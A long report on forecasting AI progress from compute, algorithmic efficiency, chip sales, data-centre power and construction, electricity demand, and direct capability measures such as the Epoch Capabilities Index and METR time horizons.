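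The framework also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and with a γ of 0.454 that requires effective compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year. If training compute grows about fourfold, better algorithms must contribute the remaining factor of about 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues calculate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37.

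They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028. In this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. When they modelled diminishing returns by letting γ decline as compute grew, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

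These delays depend heavily on the link between experiments and algorithms, which the comparison within model families does not test. The model also assumes that experimental compute, not labour, limits research. Including human researchers in the model changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that did the researchers' work could change the result much more, and Whitfill and colleagues leave out the possibility that progress accelerates through software alone. Their forecasts are best read as estimates of how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress if AI research remained short of compute.

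### Some algorithms need scale

Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the importance of compute by a different method. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach's team removed them one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed.

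Most of the inventions gave less than a twofold improvement. The total improvement at small scale was less than 100-fold, even after including generous estimates from other studies for improvements the experiments did not cover.

The largest missing part seems to be the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 2.5. Extending the same curves to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP implies a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer. The change from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's adds another factor of 3.7.

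Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times at 2023 scale. Those two changes contributed 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both improve efficiency more at larger scale.

A regression like Ho and colleagues' attributes this kind of gain to algorithms, because it appears as a rise in b. But a developer that adopted the Transformer and never increased its compute would have missed most of the benefit. If this pattern continues, a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers' ideas were as good as before.

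The measured rate of algorithmic progress per year depends on which design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's weights for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

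The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures are a long extrapolation. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%. But their analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and they did not run experiments on training data.

Tracking computing power alone may miss large gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is much slower than Ho and colleagues' sixfold a year, although private methods, larger scale and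 training after pretraining could all contribute to the difference.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some gains depend on scale but doubts that this distorts companies' own estimates much. He thinks they compare methods every few months or every year, when compute has risen perhaps threefold, rather than over a decade, when it rises by many orders of magnitude. In his invented example, a new model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP where the previous year's methods would have needed 10^26, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. At the previous year's scale, the gain would have been 2.5 times, so most of the improvement would remain if compute stopped growing, at least for the first year.

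Historical estimates that cover long periods, such as the 22,000-fold gain, are a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Recent comparisons inside an AI company could predict this quite well, but only the companies have the data to settle the question.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic released some information about its own models that weakened the case for using training compute to predict capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress.

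If a company had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and followed the old trend of increasing compute 4.5-fold a year, it would have reached about 9 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026, at least nine times what most of the Claude models used. An estimate of their compute based on the trend would therefore have been too high by about a factor of ten. Even someone who knew the true figure would have underestimated what the models could do if they ignored algorithmic progress.

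Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that compute tracks progress at the frontier of AI less accurately than outsiders expected, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also thought progress could accelerate without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. But because the statement is only about "most", Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply, it would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. If they did, training compute may still help to identify the very best models.

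A smaller model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress. If some Claude models learned this way, their totals would understate the compute used to produce them.

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The low training figures are consistent with this because labs also use compute for experiments. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed in practice, a million chips could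 perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Final training runs of that size would leave nearly all of the year's compute for experiments, larger models and customers.

### Which kind of compute should a forecaster count?

Compute spent on experiments is probably the best match for Kaplan's description, since experiments are how researchers find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

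(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling compute alone would then raise the rate of progress by 37%, while doubling both inputs would double it. Tadepalli argues that extra research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR had attributed mainly to AI's own contribution to research. The exponents are debatable, but under either explanation, someone tracking only training compute would miss much of the cause.

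Changes in the growth of experimental compute should affect algorithmic progress with a lag of some months, since in Whitfill and colleagues' model half of the effect takes months to appear. The main difficulty is that companies rarely publish how much compute they use for experiments. Anthropic has started to report how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and several years of such reports from several companies would let forecasters test whether the lag exists.

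Chip sales are much easier to follow. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI notes that signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The quarterly figures are approximate, because Epoch AI has to spread some companies' half-yearly or annual figures evenly across quarters.

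According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total capacity of installed chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than recent sales. If sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, growth in installed capacity would gradually slow to the same rate. Slower sales growth is therefore an early sign of slower growth in total capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips start running about one or two quarters after they are sold. Sellers had delivered the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. The delay can change. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks.

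Inference capacity has grown faster still. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The gap arises because newer chips have improved in ways that operations per second do not measure, such as memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model produces text one token at a time.

Inference capacity mostly determines how much people can use AI, and changes in capacity affect usage with little or no delay. It also affects what models can do on hard problems. Emberson and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Such a shortage could make usage grow more slowly than demand, even as models improved.

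| Measure | Recent growth | What it leads | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Operating capacity | One to two quarters |
| Total installed capacity | 3.3-fold a year since 2022 | Training, experiments and use combined | Depends on how owners allocate it |
| Capacity of a leading lab | About fourfold a year for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | That lab's next models | Perhaps six months to a year |
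| Compute for experiments | Too little public data | Algorithmic progress | Months |
| Training compute of one model | Four- to fivefold a year until early 2025 | Release of that model | Weeks to months |
| Inference capacity | 4.6-fold in a year | Amount of AI use | Little or none |

The lead time for a lab's computing capacity is a rough judgement that allows for experiments, training and safety tests. The lead time for a single model's training compute is the time between the end of training and release, but outsiders may not learn how much compute was used until later, if ever.

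Global chip sales only roughly indicate what the leading models can do, because the companies that build those models use only part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating chip capacity at the end of 2025. Including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still under half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other services.

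A leading lab can expand faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the global stock tripled. Spending figures suggest that this has continued. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, while OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. Some of this growth in spending may reflect higher prices rather than more computing, because the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026.

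The labs cannot keep increasing their share of the world's computing capacity indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of it and quadrupled their capacity every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. From then on, their capacity could grow little faster than the world's, and chip sales would be a much better early sign of a slowdown at the frontier than they are now. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment in AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even if there were enough electricity to run the new chips.

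## When does energy supply become the variable to watch?

More electricity adds computing capacity only when a company has chips that it cannot power. According to TechRadar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because Microsoft was short of finished buildings with power.

The scarcest input at a given moment is called the binding constraint, and it is the one whose increase would raise output. For chips and power, the relationship is

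computing capacity = speed per chip × the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

Suppose a company has a one-gigawatt site and 600,000 chips that need 1.4 kilowatts each. The site could power about 714,000, so the number of chips limits its computing capacity. Another 60,000 chips would raise capacity by 10%, while another 100 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts) would add nothing. If the company bought 300,000 more chips instead, about 186,000 would sit idle for lack of power. It would have 50% more chips but only 19% more computing capacity.

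An input predicts output only while it is what limits output, and the limiting input can differ between countries. Rui Ma, who runs a media company that covers Chinese technology, toured China's AI hubs and found that people there took energy for granted, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese developers have more trouble getting advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. A forecaster who used electricity supply to predict computing capacity in both countries would probably overestimate China's.

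### Converting a gigawatt into computing

When power is the binding constraint, a forecaster can estimate how much computing a site could do. For a one-gigawatt site that runs for 100 days, the steps are:

1. One gigawatt ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip = 714,000 chips.
2. 714,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second = 7.1 × 10^20 operations per second at full speed.
3. At 40% of full speed, the site performs 2.9 × 10^20 operations per second.
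4. Over 8.64 million seconds, that makes about 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

This is about 25 times the 10^26 operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

The 1.4 kilowatts include power for much more than the chip. Epoch AI estimates that chips draw only about 40% of the power at a leading AI data centre, and the rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and electrical losses.

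Newer chips usually draw more power but do much more computing per watt. Suppose a 2026 chip needs 2.1 kilowatts and performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. The site can then power only 476,000 chips, a third fewer than before, but in 100 days it could perform 4.1 × 10^27 operations, two thirds more than before.

The same thing happens when a company expands a real site. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of IT power, the power available to computing equipment. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028, a 4.5-fold rise in computing capacity with a 67% rise in power.

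Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. If both trends lasted three years, power would grow 12-fold and computing capacity 35-fold. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a forecaster can roughly estimate growth in computing capacity by multiplying growth in power by 1.4 for each year. The growth rates of the two records differ by about that factor, but this is weak evidence for the method, because Epoch AI often calculates a site's computing capacity from its power.

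### What outsiders can see in advance

Forecasters like energy data because a company has to apply for a grid connection, order equipment, obtain permits and clear land long before it can turn on the chips. Many of these steps leave public records, and some are visible in satellite images.

| Signal | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Application for a grid connection | Where developers want power, often years ahead | Developers withdraw most applications |
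| Orders for gas turbines | Plans for new power plants, including private ones | Many buyers have nothing to do with AI |
| Air-quality permit | Number and size of generators | Plans change, and backup generators may not cover the whole site |
| Cleared land and finished roofs | Progress of construction | Clouds, and long gaps between sharp images |
| Cooling equipment | Power that a building can use | Some designs hide it |

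Grid connection requests and data-centre announcements are the earliest signals of demand, and the least reliable. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that developers often apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for a single project, and that they eventually withdrew 72% of the American connection requests made since 2000. In October 2025, requests from data centres on the main Texas grid came to 143.5 gigawatts, while total demand there had never exceeded 85.9 gigawatts. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes a data-centre announcement as a claim on power, land and political permission, and calls such plans a useful but noisy signal of demand.

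Construction is better evidence. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where analysts can count the fans in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, then divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power. For one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

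Other estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts initially mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the power or cooling equipment is still missing. So a finished roof gives about five months' warning, and cleared land gives considerably more. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It includes planned sites only if construction has begun, which limits most of its projections to the next two or three years.

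### Larger projects take longer

Epoch AI estimates that the time from planning a project to releasing the resulting model grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. Small projects can rent chips that are already running, but the largest may need new power plants or even chip factories.

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
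| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors usually want to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for a much larger one, so longer projects should also slow the growth of investment. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

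That slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's or Anthropic's spending on computing. The estimate was also uncertain, since Epoch AI thought it plausible that each tenfold increase would add only four months. A determined company can sometimes build much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size typically took up to two years.

Longer construction times would give forecasters earlier notice of new capacity, but would also give companies more time to change their plans. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025, the time from the start of construction to reaching one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A forecaster who knows only that work has begun could be wrong by more than two years about when a site will reach one gigawatt.

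### Can money solve the power problem?

Jason Tofsky of the investment bank Goldman Sachs thinks power is "probably the forever bottleneck" (Mills, 2026, *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns*). About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed American power plants and storage projects are waiting for grid connections. That is more than twice the capacity of the existing grid, although many of these projects will never be built. The median time from application to operation is about five years.

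The queue is slow because grid operators have to study how each new project would affect the network. They generally work in order of application, so a valuable project can wait behind a speculative one. If a developer withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for projects further back. Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them quickly. Its evidence includes the Texas grid, where 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024.

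Equipment is scarce too. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The article also reports that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data centre connections.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, Epoch AI, 2026) argues that the United States will probably manage to supply the power AI needs, because companies willing to pay for chips can usually also pay for electricity, which costs much less.

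A rough calculation supports him on cost. Epoch AI estimates that a site with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking. If that equipment lasts five years, every idle month wastes about $430 million of it. With cooling, the site might use 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $1.05 billion at ten cents each. Paying double for electricity for a year would therefore add about as much cost as leaving the equipment idle for two and a half months.

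This gives companies a strong reason to generate their own power while they wait for the grid. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site.

Data centres could also get connected sooner by using less power when the grid is busiest. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. He adds that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

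But being willing to pay for power does not guarantee getting it quickly. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that a developer has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than a data centre needs to supply it reliably from an on-site gas plant. Turbines are already in short supply, and only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects that the IEA tracked had begun clearing land or building.

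The IEA expects on-site gas to supply around 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by then if recent growth continues. On those figures, on-site gas would cover roughly a quarter of that at most, and the rest would have to come from the grid or other sources such as solar power and batteries.

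Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Goldman counted 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 directly to local opposition. A faster grid connection alone would not have saved many of these. But the two problems are related, because residents often object to higher electricity bills or to pollution from gas turbines. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near xAI's site after the company installed its turbines.

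### Which projects arrived in 2026?

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that five American sites would probably pass one gigawatt of facility power in 2026. Facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, is typically about 1.3 times IT power. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gave the IT power of the three largest sites, which allows a rough check of the prediction.

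| Site | Predicted month for one gigawatt | IT power, November 2026 | Approximate facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1.35 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February | 946 MW | 1.23 GW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March (borderline) | At most 824 MW | At most 1.07 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | At most 824 MW | At most 1.07 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1.07 GW |

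New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had probably passed the mark, although the November figures do not show when. Abilene had grown quickly from about 0.3 gigawatts in April, but the margin of error was too large to tell whether it had passed. The other two ranked below Abilene, so they had either missed the mark or barely passed it. The satellite data were right about where a large amount of capacity would appear but less reliable about the month.

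Projected completion dates have moved in both directions. Epoch AI originally expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to be fully operational by September 2027 and now expects the second quarter of 2028. In an earlier article, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but the newer projection is 1.632 gigawatts of IT power in 2028.

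Smaller and less advanced projects seem to have done worse. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and attributes this to shortages of electrical equipment. Lango (2026) reports in *Microsoft's 23,040-Chip Data Center Stalled on a Power Problem* that Microsoft pulled out of a site run by Nscale, which builds AI data centres, after problems with grid access. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the site's 23,040 chips would have needed about 48 megawatts, less than a twentieth of what New Carlisle has.

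These results conflict less than they appear to, because Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only after construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. This excludes many of the projects that fail because they can't get power or permission. Power may therefore determine which projects go ahead without greatly delaying the largest ones. Extrapolating from the largest sites would make forecasts too optimistic about the rest. Counting cancellations would exaggerate the loss of computing capacity, because companies can often install the same chips somewhere else.

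It is also hard to tell whether a shortage of computing comes from a lack of power or a lack of chips. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* describes strong demand for Amazon's cloud computing, but a lack of either could have left Amazon with too little to sell. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. If that shortage limits chip production, extra power will add little computing capacity at companies that have room for more chips.

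The most direct test would be a count of chips that owners have bought but cannot yet run, but nobody publishes one. Epoch AI's estimates would not reveal a growing number of idle chips, because they assume a fixed delay between sale and operation. The delays that companies report are more informative. For example, CoreWeave's faster installation in late 2025 suggests that power was not limiting it then. If several large chip buyers reported longer delays while chip sales kept rising, the case for watching power would be much stronger.

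Permits could become more important than either chips or power. DCD reported in November 2026 that voters across the United States had approved local moratoria and other restrictions on data centres. Such votes can stop a project that has both chips and power, and their effect would not be visible in satellite images until construction failed to begin.

### Electricity demand, with and without AI

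Analysts can check forecasts of electricity demand sooner than forecasts of new sites, because consumption figures appear every year. In 2025, the IEA projected that the world's data centres would consume about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024, according to International Business Times' *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (2026). The IEA's 2026 update starts from 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030.

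Consumption grew by 17% in 2025, which so far fits the updated projection of about 14% average growth a year. Goldman expects data-centre power demand to rise by 170% between 2025 and 2030, or about 22% a year. Growth in 2025 fell between the two rates, so it gives little reason to prefer either forecast.

Most of these data centres do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. The IEA found that consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, about three times as fast as the total. Total consumption rose by 70 TWh, so unless other data centres cut their consumption, AI-focused sites added at most 70 TWh. At 50% growth, that means they used at most 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025, or 43% of the 2025 total.

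Even the figure for AI-focused sites understates how quickly computing is growing.

| Measure | Recent growth |
|---|---|
| Electricity use of all data centres | 17% in 2025 |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres | 50% in 2025 |
| Power capacity of specialised AI data centres tracked by the IEA | More than threefold in 18 months, or at least twofold a year |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | Doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year |

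Consumption lags behind power capacity partly because owners fill new buildings with servers gradually. Computing grows faster than power because chips keep improving. A forecaster who used total data-centre consumption as an indicator of AI computing would have seen 17% growth in a year when the world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled.

The IEA projects that electricity consumption at AI-focused sites will triple between 2025 and 2030. This implies growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA cites bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and chips as a reason not to expect faster growth in the near term. If consumption instead kept growing by 50% a year, it would be 7.6 times as high in 2030 as in 2025. The figure for 2026 will be the first test of the expected slowdown, and growth near 50% would suggest that these bottlenecks limit consumption less than the IEA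 believes.

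## Can capability be measured directly instead?

Forecasting AI capability from power or chips requires several rough conversions. Forecasters can avoid them by measuring capability directly and extending its trend. That trend already includes the effects of better algorithms, better data and experiments that outsiders never hear about. The low training compute of the 2026 Claude models would not have misled anyone who used this method.

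*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores and tested them on past data. Some predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating, which rises when people prefer a model's answers to those of its rivals, and then used that measure to predict the score. The forecasts that Apollo Research published from this work use release date to predict Elo rating and Elo rating to predict the benchmark score, so they do not use compute.

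But a date does not cause progress, so it predicts scores only while the real causes keep growing at their usual rates. A capability trend also changes only after the capabilities themselves have changed. Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points a year and each score could be off by three points either way. If progress halves, the best model will be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months, barely more than the error in its score. A fall in chip orders might have given a warning before the slowdown began.

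METR acknowledged this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the risk from further development partly by extrapolating its own capability measure six months ahead, but it could not rule out that something such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute would break the trend.

### Why single benchmarks wear out

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score more than 93% by answering correctly.

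A benchmark with so little room left for improvement is saturated. On a plot of MMLU scores, progress seems almost to stop after 2023, even though GPT-4.1 closed more than half of the remaining gap to 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Contamination causes the opposite error. If the questions and answers appear in a model's training data, the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of the full set. It will score 70%, and its successor may score higher just because its training data included more of the answers. Test makers can keep their questions private, but then outsiders can't check them.

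### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A capability index gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks, so that hard tests can take over when easy ones fill up. The difficulty is that 60% on one test may represent more ability than 90% on another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* solved this with item response theory, a method from educational testing, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

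probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (capability of the model − difficulty of the question))

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is zero. The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a whole benchmark, the formula gives the expected score instead of the probability.

Suppose there is an easy test and a hard one, and a is 1 for both. One model scores 73% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. The curve gives 73% at x = 1 and 12% at x = −2, so this model is one unit above the easy test and two below the hard one, which means the hard test is three units harder. A second model takes only the easy test and scores 88%, which puts it two units above that test. A third takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so it is level with the hard test and three units above the easy one. The third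 model is therefore more capable than the second, even though they took different tests.

With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By June 2026 the highest score in Epoch AI's data was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. Its 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, so the index could not clearly rank it above GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7.

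The points have no meaning outside the index. Two equal steps in capability can raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, and a rise from 150 to 160 points may be worth less to a user than a rise from 130 to 140. The index also covers only what its benchmarks test.

### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon has a more natural unit. METR's researchers pay skilled people to attempt software tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours. They then give the same tasks to AI systems and fit a curve to the results:

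probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ of the horizon − log₂ of the task's length))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.6 and a horizon of ten hours, a model should complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR researcher David Rein. The model will still fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes, and the figure does not mean it can work unsupervised for nearly five hours.

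By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* (2026). People in METR's original study had at most eight hours for each task, so a 14.5-hour horizon depends on estimates of how long harder tasks would take or on extending the curve past the data. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, one more success or failure among the longest tasks can change its horizon by hours.

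Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR now also calculates its own capability index, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

Horizons and indexes can rank the same models differently. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The newsletter gives GPT-5.3-Codex a horizon of 6.5 hours, less than half that of Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher on the ECI, at 156.2 against 155.0, although the difference was within the margin of error.

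### The acceleration of 2024

Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in time horizons by 40% in October. The evidence for a break in the earlier Rosetta Stone scores had been borderline, so a different test was worthwhile.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's researchers tested how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, predicted four measures of capability. They fitted each curve to the early part of each record and compared its predictions with later results, mainly over the following six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test. For ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved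 two to three times as fast. Epoch AI later put the rates at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this test, models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not directed recent reinforcement learning at this kind of restricted work. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

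The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it looks. Someone forecasting AI's effects on fields such as nursing or sales should not assume that progress there doubled too.

The acceleration may also have been limited to one company. In late 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. OpenAI's best score rose by about 17 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at almost the same rate from then until April 2026. Anthropic's rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude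 Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates depend heavily on which models begin and end each period.

If nostalgebraist is right, each company got a single boost when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the acceleration at Anthropic may have little to do with AI speeding up research. The industry's trend would then accelerate again only if another company had yet to get its boost and was far enough ahead to set the pace, or if somebody found a new method.

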